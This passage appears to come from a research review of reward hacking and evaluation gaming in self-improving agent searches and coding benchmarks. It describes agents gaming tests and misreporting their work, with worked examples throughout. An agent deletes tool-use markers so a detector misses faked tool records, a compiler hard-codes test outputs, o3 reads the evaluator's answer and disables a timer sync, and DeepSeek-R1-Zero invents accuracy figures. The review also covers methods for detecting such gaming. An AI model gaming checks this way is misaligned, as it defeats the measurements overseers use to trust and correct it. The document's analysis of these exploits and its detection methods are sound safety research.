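To detect faked tool records, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function looked for those markers in the model's own text. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool record instead of calling the tool.

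The search tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding detected inventions. If none were detected, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2.

This design had two weaknesses. The detector counted the model's text as a success if it contained no markers, even if the markers had disappeared altogether. The code that wrote the markers was also part of the agent that the search was editing, so the agents could change the markers despite instructions not to.

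The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 achieved the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several fixes, such as deleting records of tool runs that never happened. This is at least a partial fix, because a deleted record can't mislead the agent later, even if the model still produces false ones.

However, the score is weak evidence that the fix worked. An agent that fabricated tool use on 30 percent of tasks would still avoid doing so on three independent tasks about a third of the time. The description of the code changes is better evidence.

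Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers and recorded each tool's name, input and result in a new format. The agent still invented tool use, but the detector could no longer recognize it. This exploits the validity gap, and testing on 300 tasks instead of three would not have revealed it.

### Accident or deliberate exploit

The perfect score may have been an accident that the search kept. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during code editing, so agent 114's parent could not see how the detector worked. The comments in the edit describe a switch to a structured format, and the new record contains the same information as the old one. A programmer tidying up a log might make the same change. One such edit in 150 rounds is enough to produce a perfect score.

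The parent did have some information, however. Its instructions to leave the markers alone were a hint that they mattered, and the search gave agents feedback from their evaluation logs. The comments are also poor evidence of motive, because they describe what the edit does but not why the model made it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could read the checking functions. Accidents alone don't explain this well, because agents that can read the functions should be less likely to break them by mistake. The increase suggests that some agents used what they read to raise their scores. But the researchers give no rates, and agent 114's parent could not read the functions.

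For agent 114, an accident is therefore at least as plausible as a deliberate exploit, while deliberate exploitation is more likely in the runs with a visible detector. In either case, the model disobeyed an explicit instruction and the scoring rule rewarded the result. According to Sakana AI, the search removed the markers "in some cases", so other agents may have done the same as agent 114. The researchers found the problem by reading the code changes, which the archive records for every agent.

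### Separate public and private scores in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI separated the score that guides an agent's work from the score that decides whether to keep the agent. Their system, AIDE², ran the eight-day search described earlier.

In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task within a fixed budget. The tasks cover machine learning, algorithms for problems such as scheduling, and the software around language models. The agent sees a public score after each attempt, then submits one final solution. A program scores it on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

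Suppose a research agent tends to write special cases for the public examples. Its public scores rise, but its solutions do poorly on the private data, so the outer loop rejects the agent. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A search that used only the public score would have accepted them. Some of these disagreements between public and private scores are probably noise, since a rewrite that changes nothing important can score slightly higher on one set of data and slightly lower on another.

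The outer loop selects rewrites by their private grade, so picking the best of 99 inflates that grade. It rose from 0.703 to 0.778 in seven accepted steps, an average of about 0.011 per step. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small relative to the variation between runs, so some of the accepted steps may have been luck. Private data also can't expose a trick that raises both scores equally, such as exploiting a bug in shared scoring code.

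In the main run, the outer agent was a fixed, human-built product that Weco uses commercially, and it edited a simpler, related agent, so this run was not fully self-referential either. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues used an agent from the middle of the main run as the outer agent. Its average final grade over three runs was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. They call the comparison inconclusive.

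### Results on held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. The table gives average scores with one standard error. Higher is better in every column.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench, %) | Weather model (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
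| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so its grade did not rise only through overfitting to the selection tasks. The claim that it matches or exceeds the human-built agent is also fair, but only its lead on ALE-Bench is clear. Its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within the noise, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs.

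Part of the improvement came from shorter prompts. The starting agent put its full history of attempts into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. The final agent's prompts were up to about 50 times smaller, which left more of a fixed budget for further attempts. This is a real efficiency gain and has little to do with exploiting a score.

### The decline in gaming on kernel tasks

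The evidence on gaming is weaker. Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 pairs, each combining a kernel with a training program for one of three neural networks. A pair counted as gaming if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster on its own but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. As in the earlier kernel study by Zhao and colleagues, this definition can include working kernels whose gains do not carry over.

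The fall in the rate from 55 to 32 percent represents a drop from 21 pairs to 12. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time. But some pairs share a kernel or a training program, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker. The human-built agent's rate of 39 percent represents 15 pairs, so the final agent leads by three, which could easily be luck.

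The rate also depends on how often an agent finds a fast kernel. An agent that never made a kernel faster would have a gaming rate of zero. The decline could therefore reflect fewer apparent speed-ups as well as more genuine ones.

Srikanth and colleagues do not identify the cause of the decline. One possible cause is a line that the final agent adds to every coding prompt, reminding the model that a hidden dataset will determine the score and telling it to prefer robust approaches. If that line caused the decline, a developer could get the same benefit by adding it to the starting agent. Testing the starting agent with the line and the final agent without it would help show whether the line was responsible.

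Another new feature penalizes candidates whose scores are unusually far from those of the other top candidates. This penalty is an unlikely cause, because it never changed which solution the agent submitted when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs.

The study as a whole also calls for caution because all the discovered agents in the held-out tests came from one run, which accepted seven rewrites. Two further runs accepted only two and four. Weco built both the system and the commercial agent it was compared with, and the gaming measure follows the team's own earlier work. The results aren't wrong for these reasons, but an independent team might choose different tasks or definitions.

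### The repaired scoring script

AIDE² also changed part of its own evaluation. The private scoring script for one task had a fault that made every test case fail if any one did. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair made the measurement more accurate, but it is weak evidence of a preference for honest scoring. It would also tend to raise the agent's grade, because a solution that failed one case could now get credit for the others, so a search that selected only for a higher grade would keep the patch too. Agent 114's edit also changed how the evaluation worked and raised the score, but it made the measurement less accurate, so a higher score alone does not show whether an edit improved the measurement.

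The patch also shows that an agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, so the separation was incomplete. The patch may have helped raise the grade without making the agent better at research. It can't explain the gains on the four held-out benchmarks, which did not use that script.

### Hyperagents and the spread of false scores

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. They apply the extended system to coding, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, designing rewards for a simulated robot, and grading olympiad mathematics. They name evaluation gaming as a risk, but report no cases of it in their main results or in their analysis of the agents' code changes.

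The design may have helped prevent gaming. Partly for that purpose, the evaluator and task data are outside the code that agents can edit, so an agent could not just remove a detector's markers. The researchers also keep the final test tasks separate, but point out that this only stops agents from seeing the test data, not from gaming the training score.

One edit to the mathematics grader is a borderline case. It added an instruction for the model to expect about 35 percent of solutions to earn full marks and another 35 percent to earn zero. This can improve accuracy on any sample with a similar mix, including held-out tasks from the same benchmark, but it could bias the grader when most solutions are good or most are bad. Whether the edit is useful calibration or a validity gap depends on where people use the grader.

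Some reported gains also overstate how much the agents learned. On the paper-acceptance task, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing in the right format would have scored about 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

*Hyperagents* also gives an exact rule for choosing parents, similar to the one in the original system. With *αᵢ* as an agent's score, *m* as the average of the three best scores in the archive and *nᵢ* as the agent's number of working children, its weight is

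$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight, so an exploit that raises an agent's score could spread quickly. Suppose an archive holds three agents with no children yet. Two have genuine scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and the third has a false score of 0.9 from an exploit. The average score *m* is 0.6, and the search picks the exploiting agent about 71 percent of the time.

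Now suppose that agent has three children that all inherit the exploit and score 0.9. The average of the top three rises to 0.9, and the search has about a 98 percent chance of selecting one of the four agents with the exploit. The penalty for having many children reduces the original agent's weight, but it doesn't yet apply to the children. The agents without the exploit remain in the archive, but the search will rarely build on them.

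### Why the two systems behaved differently

The tool-use experiment and AIDE² differ most clearly in how well they protected the measurement. In the tool-use experiment, a simple edit to the agent's log could disable the detector, whereas AIDE² required agents to submit solutions that worked on unseen data. The scoring patch shows that this protection had gaps, but most ways of raising the grade still required better solutions.

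The tool-use search also scored each agent on three tasks, while AIDE² used tasks from three areas and ran each one several times. Using more tasks reduces the effect of luck, and varying them makes it harder for one trick to raise the whole grade. A fault in the shared scoring code would still affect every score.

In both systems, the model that proposed changes could see some private evaluation information. In the original SWE-bench search, it could read the benchmark's private tests, according to the prompt that Zhang and colleagues reprint in *Hyperagents*. The prompt asked for general improvements rather than fixes for one issue. In AIDE², the outer agent saw the private grades and could examine the results of each evaluation.

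The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a much older model to edit its agents (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) than AIDE² did (Claude Opus 4.7). A newer model may follow instructions more reliably, or it may find exploits that are harder to notice.

Agent 114's perfect score is a single confirmed exploit of the search's own score. The figures of 55 and 32 percent describe how often agents produced misleading kernels on separate tasks, so they do not measure how often AIDE² gamed its own score.

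The comparison therefore can't show how much separating the scores contributed. Rerunning AIDE² with selection on the public score would test this directly. The equivalent test for the tool-use experiment would be to move the code that writes the markers to a place the agents can't access and see whether the search still produced perfect scores without a real fix.

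## Tests that separate overfitting from exploits

A developer can find out what produced a search's gain by changing one condition at a time and rescoring the winning version. The table gives the predicted effect of each change on the winner's lead over the starting version, for three possible causes of a false gain. In practice, gains often have several causes, so the effects will usually be partial.

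| Check | Chance fit to the search set | Judge bias | Faulty scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples, same evaluator | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Gain usually stays |
| Same examples, different evaluator | Gain mostly stays | Gain shrinks, unless the new judge has the same bias | Gain disappears if the new code lacks the fault |
| New kind of task, same evaluator | Gain disappears | Gain stays if the judge likes the same feature there | Gain stays if the fault affects the new task |
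| Repeated runs, same examples and evaluator | Gain shrinks by the part due to lucky runs | Gain stays | Gain usually stays |
| Reading the candidate | May show names or values from search examples | May show only ordinary advice on style | May show code or text that does no useful work |

### Changing the examples or the evaluator

Scoring a pipeline on fresh examples with the same evaluator measures the sampling gap, which was 6 points for the company's winning pipeline. With 200 fresh questions, the new score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a 6-point drop is only about twice the typical random error. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points.

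Wahi automates this check by showing a warning whenever an edit raises the training pass rate but not the held-out pass rate. The warning will often be wrong on small held-out sets. For example, an edit that fixes 5 percent of all cases and breaks none has a 38 percent chance of fixing none of 19 held-out cases.

Testing on more fresh examples may not reveal a fault in the scoring code. One of Wahi's searches tuned the prompt of a judge that rated several qualities of code from 1 to 5, and a rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, so the scoring code filled in a 3 for every quality. The search kept the rewrite because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The error fell because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings were.

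Repeated runs and new code samples with similar reference scores would give the same result. Scoring code that treated a missing rating as a failure would have rejected the prompt, and anyone who read the prompt would have noticed that the rubric was gone.

Changing the evaluator while keeping the examples has the opposite weakness, because it can miss overfitting. If the winning prompt contains the right answer to a question used in the search, every accurate evaluator will mark that answer right. A drop in score doesn't prove that the original evaluator was biased, since it may have made a few random errors in the winning prompt's favour.

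Sometimes the developer needs to change the test environment instead of the scoring rule. Wahi describes agents that passed every case by reading stored answers from their environment. Without access to those answers, they passed 68 percent. Wahi now plants "canary" cases that an agent can pass only by cheating. The developer could include a question whose stored answer is deliberately false. A pipeline that gave that answer would almost certainly have read it. This detects leaked answers but not a judge's bias toward long answers.

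To measure both gaps, the company needs fresh answers graded by both the judge and company employees. Suppose employees grade 300 answers from the winning version, and find that 10 percent of the 300 are wrong answers the judge accepted and 1 percent are right answers it rejected. The validity gap is then 9 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Employees must also grade 300 answers from the starting version to check whether the search widened the gap. If the starting gap is 4 points, the increase is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.3, so even 600 hand-graded answers are barely enough to show that the gap widened.

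### New kinds of task and repeated runs

A new kind of task can expose a solution that is too narrow, but it may also just be harder. The SpecBench benchmark from Zhao and colleagues has examples of both. In one run, the search had already found a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but it selected a program that had memorized the test inputs. That program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

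In another task, an agent wrote a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The program had separate code for each type of query, and these pieces could not share information when a hidden test combined query types. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents could combine features but had received no feedback on doing so. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because combining the features was too difficult. Adding such tests therefore helps distinguish a solution that fitted narrow tests from one that reached the limit of the agent's ability.

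Repeating the entire search with a new search set is more informative than rerunning one candidate, which shows only how much its score varies by chance between runs. If five searches on five different sets of questions all end with long answers full of quotations, the pattern is unlikely to be a chance fit to one set. Either the judge gives higher scores to quotations regardless of their value or the quotations improve the answers, and distinguishing the two requires another evaluator.

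### Reading the candidate

Reading a pipeline's prompts and code works best for finding explicit tricks, such as a line of code that checks for one particular input. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) contrasts these with implicit tricks, where a model takes a shortcut but writes plausible reasoning that hides it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) notes that such shortcuts can arise naturally in tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions. If the inner model takes the shortcut, the pipeline's prompts and code may look normal.

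A suspicious line may also have no effect on the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed a loose evaluator and failed a strict one on the same test inputs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested whether a model can judge programs by reading them. The researchers gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three commercial coding agents running 2025 models. The agents could open and edit the visible tests, but the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. A model judge then read each problem and the final program, and people reviewed the programs that any check flagged.

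On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The hidden tests were less reliable. Nine programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Of the other five, two had hard-coded answers and three used heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed value for large ones. Three more heuristic programs passed all the visible and hidden tests.

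The judge's good record is based on only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not review most of the unflagged programs, so a trick that got past every check would not appear in the count. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues expect larger codebases to be harder. They cite a study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench.

### Compressing the winner into a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues developed a check for overfitting that depends on how much information a winning strategy needs. They used Claude Opus for every role:

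1. An explorer agent repeatedly edits training code, trains a model and receives its score on validation examples that it cannot open.
2. At each new best score, called a checkpoint, a compressor agent reads the explorer's logs and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only this description and the training data, and trains its own model.
4. The reproduction succeeds if the explorer's validation result is at most 5 percent better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

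A 32-token description can hold few details about thousands of validation examples, so a gain that depends on many such details should disappear. The researchers ran the test on eight datasets, covering tables, text, image classification, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between answers. Reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the count was the same with 64 tokens. All three failures came from image classification. Replacing the explorer's scores with the one-bit feedback described earlier also reduced performance little or not at all.

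Reproducers given a blank description matched only the explorer's first checkpoint, so the descriptions carried useful information. However, the 5 percent threshold is easy to meet on some datasets. With blank descriptions, reproducers reached 91.1 percent accuracy on the sentiment task and 79.2 percent on the census task, while the best models found with one-bit feedback reached 94.3 and 81.9 percent. The blank versions would therefore have counted as successful reproductions. These two datasets supplied 8 of the 41 checkpoints.

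The formal guarantee is also weak. For descriptions of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*|, the union bound gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6 points for 50,000. This margin applies to the reproducer's model but not the explorer's, although a close match between the two is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple.

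To check that the method could fail, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, reproduction failed at all 38 and at 6 of the other 64.

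Some of those six may have been mildly overfitted, because the researchers counted any checkpoint with a gap of 10 percent or less as honest. False alarms would matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5 percent of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36 percent of the flags would be correct. The test also used blatant overfitting, so it doesn't show how well the method detects subtler cases.

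The method has no obvious way to detect a judge's bias. An instruction to write long, confident answers full of quotations takes about a dozen tokens. A fresh pipeline that followed it would score well with the same biased judge, so the reproduction would succeed. The experiments did not test this because none of the eight datasets used a model judge as the evaluator.

The compression test can also miss overfitting when the search set is small. The company's overfitted line "The hotel limit is 180 euros" is short enough to pass through the compressor unchanged. With only 200 examples, the formal margin for a 32-token description is about 98 points, so a successful reproduction guarantees almost nothing.

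### What published reward hacking rates count

Many studies report a rate of "reward hacking", but the term can cover overfitting, lack of ability and exploits. In the EvilGenie results, the rate depends heavily on the definition. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 3 programs, or 2 percent. Six programs, or 4 percent, passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and two of these were honest attempts. If heuristics are counted along with hard-coded answers, the total is 33 programs, or 23 percent.

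SpecBench calls any difference between the visible and hidden pass rates a reward hacking gap. But when Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, they found few deliberate exploits, and most failures involved edge cases or combined features. Weaker models had larger gaps because they scored about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. One would expect this if they were simply worse at building complete programs.

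The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, but larger programs are harder to write. The benchmark gives good evidence that visible tests overstate quality but much weaker evidence about how often agents cheat.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking. In one task, a model wrote a program to compute a total from a list of numbers. The program returned the right totals for the two visible lists and zero for everything else. In another task, the same model wrote a general sorting method that missed a boundary condition. Both programs passed their visible tests, but Khalifa and colleagues counted only the first as reward hacking. They used a model judge to separate such cases. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to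 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

The choice of denominator for the exploit rate can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a strong model passes the visible tests in 80 of 100 attempts and exploits them in 8 of those 80, while a weak model passes in 10 of 100 and exploits them in 5 of those 10. The strong model exploits the tests more often per attempt (8 percent against 5), but less often per pass (10 percent against 50). Khalifa and colleagues divide by passes, so that a model doesn't appear honest just because it solves nothing. But this leaves out failed attempts to cheat, such as the hard-coded programs in EvilGenie that did not pass the visible tests.

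*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair faults, reports attempts, exploits, and successful exploits separately. A model judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, though most of the actions at this level did not affect the outcome. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, and the exploit is successful if the run also earns the reward. The same runs can therefore have a high rate of attempts and a low rate of successful exploits.

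Gaming rates also depend on whether a system can pass the task honestly. EvilGenie includes nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contain cases that break the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these and on one of the other 145 problems.

*EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining different mechanisms into one rate. It recommends that studies report what they count as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made and how they decided what was an exploit. It also asks whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. For an outer search, a developer can partly check this by fixing the evaluator and rescoring the whole archive. Candidates that relied on the fault will lose their lead, while weak candidates that did not rely on it will score about the same as before.

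## Whether the search or the model inside it produced the exploit

An exploit reaches the finished pipeline only if the proposer model writes it and the outer search keeps it. A developer who finds one may want to know whether changing the model or the search's selection rule is more likely to prevent others.

### Proposing an exploit and selecting it

Suppose each proposal is an exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every exploit outscores every honest candidate. The winner is honest only if all *k* proposals are honest, so

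$$P(\text{the winner is an exploit})=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, this probability is 63 percent. A developer who tested the model on a single proposal would almost always see no exploit, but most searches with the same model would end in one.

How much harm selection does depends on how often the model writes overrated outputs. Wahi illustrates this with an invented model that has five possible outputs, each with a fixed probability, a true quality from 0 to 1 and a score. The search draws some samples and keeps the one with the highest score. In one version, the score overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely writes. In the other, it overrates a worthless output that the model writes half the time. The formulas give these results:

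| Samples | Rare fault: overrated picks | Rare fault: average quality | Common fault: overrated picks | Common fault: average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.31 | 50% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.48 | 75% | 0.18 |
| 8 | 28% | 0.68 | over 99% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.29 | 100% | 0.00 |

With the rare fault, searching over 8 samples more than doubles average quality, even though overrated picks become seven times as common. By 100 samples, almost every pick is overrated and average quality is slightly below where it started. A shorter search would solve most of this problem. With the common fault, searching over even two samples does harm, so the developer has to change the model or the score.

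### A controlled comparison

A full experiment would test all eight combinations of a strong or weak proposer model, selection by score or at random, and visible or hidden evaluator code. The first three contrasts in the table each change one of these conditions, and the fourth changes the feedback.

| Contrast | What a higher exploit rate in the first condition shows |
|---|---|
| Strong or weak proposer, with random picks | The stronger model writes more exploits without help from selection |
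| Highest score or random pick, from the same candidates | Selection favours exploits that are already in the pool |
| Visible or hidden evaluator, with random picks | The proposer uses what it reads about the evaluator |
| Scores shown to the proposer or withheld | Feedback leads the proposer to write more exploits |

The fourth contrast is needed because an outer search uses scores both to pick winners and to guide later proposals. Picking winners at random removes only the first use. If exploits still appear when the evaluator is hidden, they may be habits the model learned in training, or accidents like the possible one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment.

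The second contrast is easy to run, because a researcher can generate one pool of candidates and apply both rules to it. A researcher can also vary how strongly the rule favors high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with models that control robots, using 75 candidate actions at a time and rules that range from picking at random to always taking the highest score. Strong selection favors actions with overestimated scores, while weak selection makes too little use of the information in the scores. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

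Even the full experiment would not show that, say, 30 percent of the problem comes from the model. Suppose the weak model writes exploits 0.1 percent of the time and the strong one 1 percent. The formula gives these chances of returning an exploit:

| | Random pick | Highest score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong model | 1.0% | 63.4% |

Using both the strong model and selection raises the chance by 63.3 percentage points. If the developer upgrades the model first and then adds selection, the upgrade accounts for 0.9 points, or about 1 percent of the rise. If selection comes first, the upgrade accounts for 53.9 points, or 85 percent. Ratios also depend on the order, since selection multiplies the chance by 95 with the weak model and by 63 with the strong one. The developer can report the rates for all four combinations of model and selection, but any single percentage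 for the upgrade's share depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

### Models and search strategies in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI made part of this comparison in SpecBench, published in May 2026. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each reference solution passes both the visible tests of single features and the hidden tests that combine them, so the hidden tests can be passed.

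The researchers tested three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. They ran them under three search strategies:

- **Linear** improves one version after another and returns the last.
- **Autoresearch** also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- **AIDE** builds a tree of versions. It expands the highest-scoring one by drafting, debugging or improving code.

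The gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three search strategies. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The strongest models had smaller gaps on average, but even they did not eliminate them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that search strategy mattered less than model capability.

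That conclusion fits the Claude Code results, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. Linear comes closest to a search without selection because it returns its last version whatever the score, but the agent inside it still runs the visible tests and revises its code until they pass. All the strategies therefore put the agent under pressure from the same score, and none hides the visible tests. The agents also differ in both their software and their models. Changing the outer selection rule had no consistent effect, but the results do not show what would happen without any pressure from the score.

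The typical gap did not disappear as the number of search steps grew, and the 90th-percentile gap often increased. With Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed flatter. Extra steps give an agent time to build better programs, but also to add fixes for individual tests.

Program size mattered more clearly. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. In the fitted trend, the gap grows by 27 points with each tenfold increase in size, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

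### The memorizing compiler

The compiler that memorized its test inputs came from an AIDE run with Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table. Its "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of each program it received, looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests, compared with 53 percent for a real compiler from the same run, but none of the hidden tests.

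The model and the search both contributed. Small random edits would almost never produce a working table like this, so the strategy came from the model. But AIDE chose the table over the real compiler because the table scored 97 and the compiler scored 53. If AIDE had ranked the same two programs by hidden score, it would have returned the real compiler. If Codex had never written the table, AIDE's rule would have favoured an honest version.

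Deliberate exploits like this one were rare in the benchmark. On the compiler task, AIDE runs had gaps of 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. The gaps of zero came from programs that did not work at all, so a small gap does not always mean a genuine solution.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise without a search against the benchmark's visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision with a different set of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. In almost all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its original tests hadn't checked for this because they contained only valid programs. The hidden score also overstates how well the compiler does on unfamiliar tests, because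 about half of the hidden tests came from the set used to develop it.

### Models that game tests without an outer search

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes exploits in individual runs, where no outer search chose the result. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program looked through the running scoring code for the answer the evaluator had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

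o3 tried to game the score in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 did it in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have suggested exploits and made them easier. But METR notes that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different, so this is not a clean test of visibility.

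How much a search adds depends on the task, as these rates show. If a model attempted exploits at the HCAST rate, and every attempt succeeded and outscored honest work, a search over 100 proposals would return an exploit about half the time. This is an upper estimate, since some attempts fail. On the task where o3 gamed every run, a search could hardly raise the rate.

Misunderstanding what the user wanted does not explain o3's behaviour well. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On another task, o3 planned to game the score in 80 percent of runs both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. With 20 runs per prompt, only a large effect of that request would have been visible.

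In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming by making honest success impossible. They changed tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task, then told the models to follow the task. Any program that passed had to break that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one altered version of SWE-bench, but only 2.9 percent of a similar set of shorter LiveCodeBench problems.

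Repeated attempts explained little of the cheating. On one set of SWE-bench tasks, the average cheating rate was 33 percent with a single submission and 38 percent with several submissions and feedback on failures. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but a model that can't see an altered test has almost no way to guess the wrong answer it requires, so this drop is a better measure of the opportunity to cheat than of the willingness to do so.

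The prompt had a much larger effect. On one set of altered LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the original problems. An outer search over prompts could therefore replace the strict prompt with the loose one if some of its tests were faulty, because the loose prompt would score higher. The search would then raise the exploit rate without changing the model.

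More recent evidence comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of one set of tasks in about 80 percent of attempts. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful fixes.

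These figures count different things, and finding a published fix requires less skill than breaking into a scoring program. Still, the figures show that recent models often look for a way around a test even when no outer search is choosing among their answers.

### Reinforcement learning and exploit rates

METR did not reward o3 for high scores in its evaluations, so it takes the gaming as evidence that the model learned the habit during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, but its result stays in the model's weights. A model that games a test on its first attempt may therefore be repeating behavior that its training rewarded.

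*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it. The tasks had honest solutions but also allowed shortcuts. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the models' later training differed in other ways, and Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.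 The rates for each type of task also need clarification, because some are as low as 0.4 percent, while a single exploit in the roughly 60 to 70 cases described per type would exceed 1 percent.

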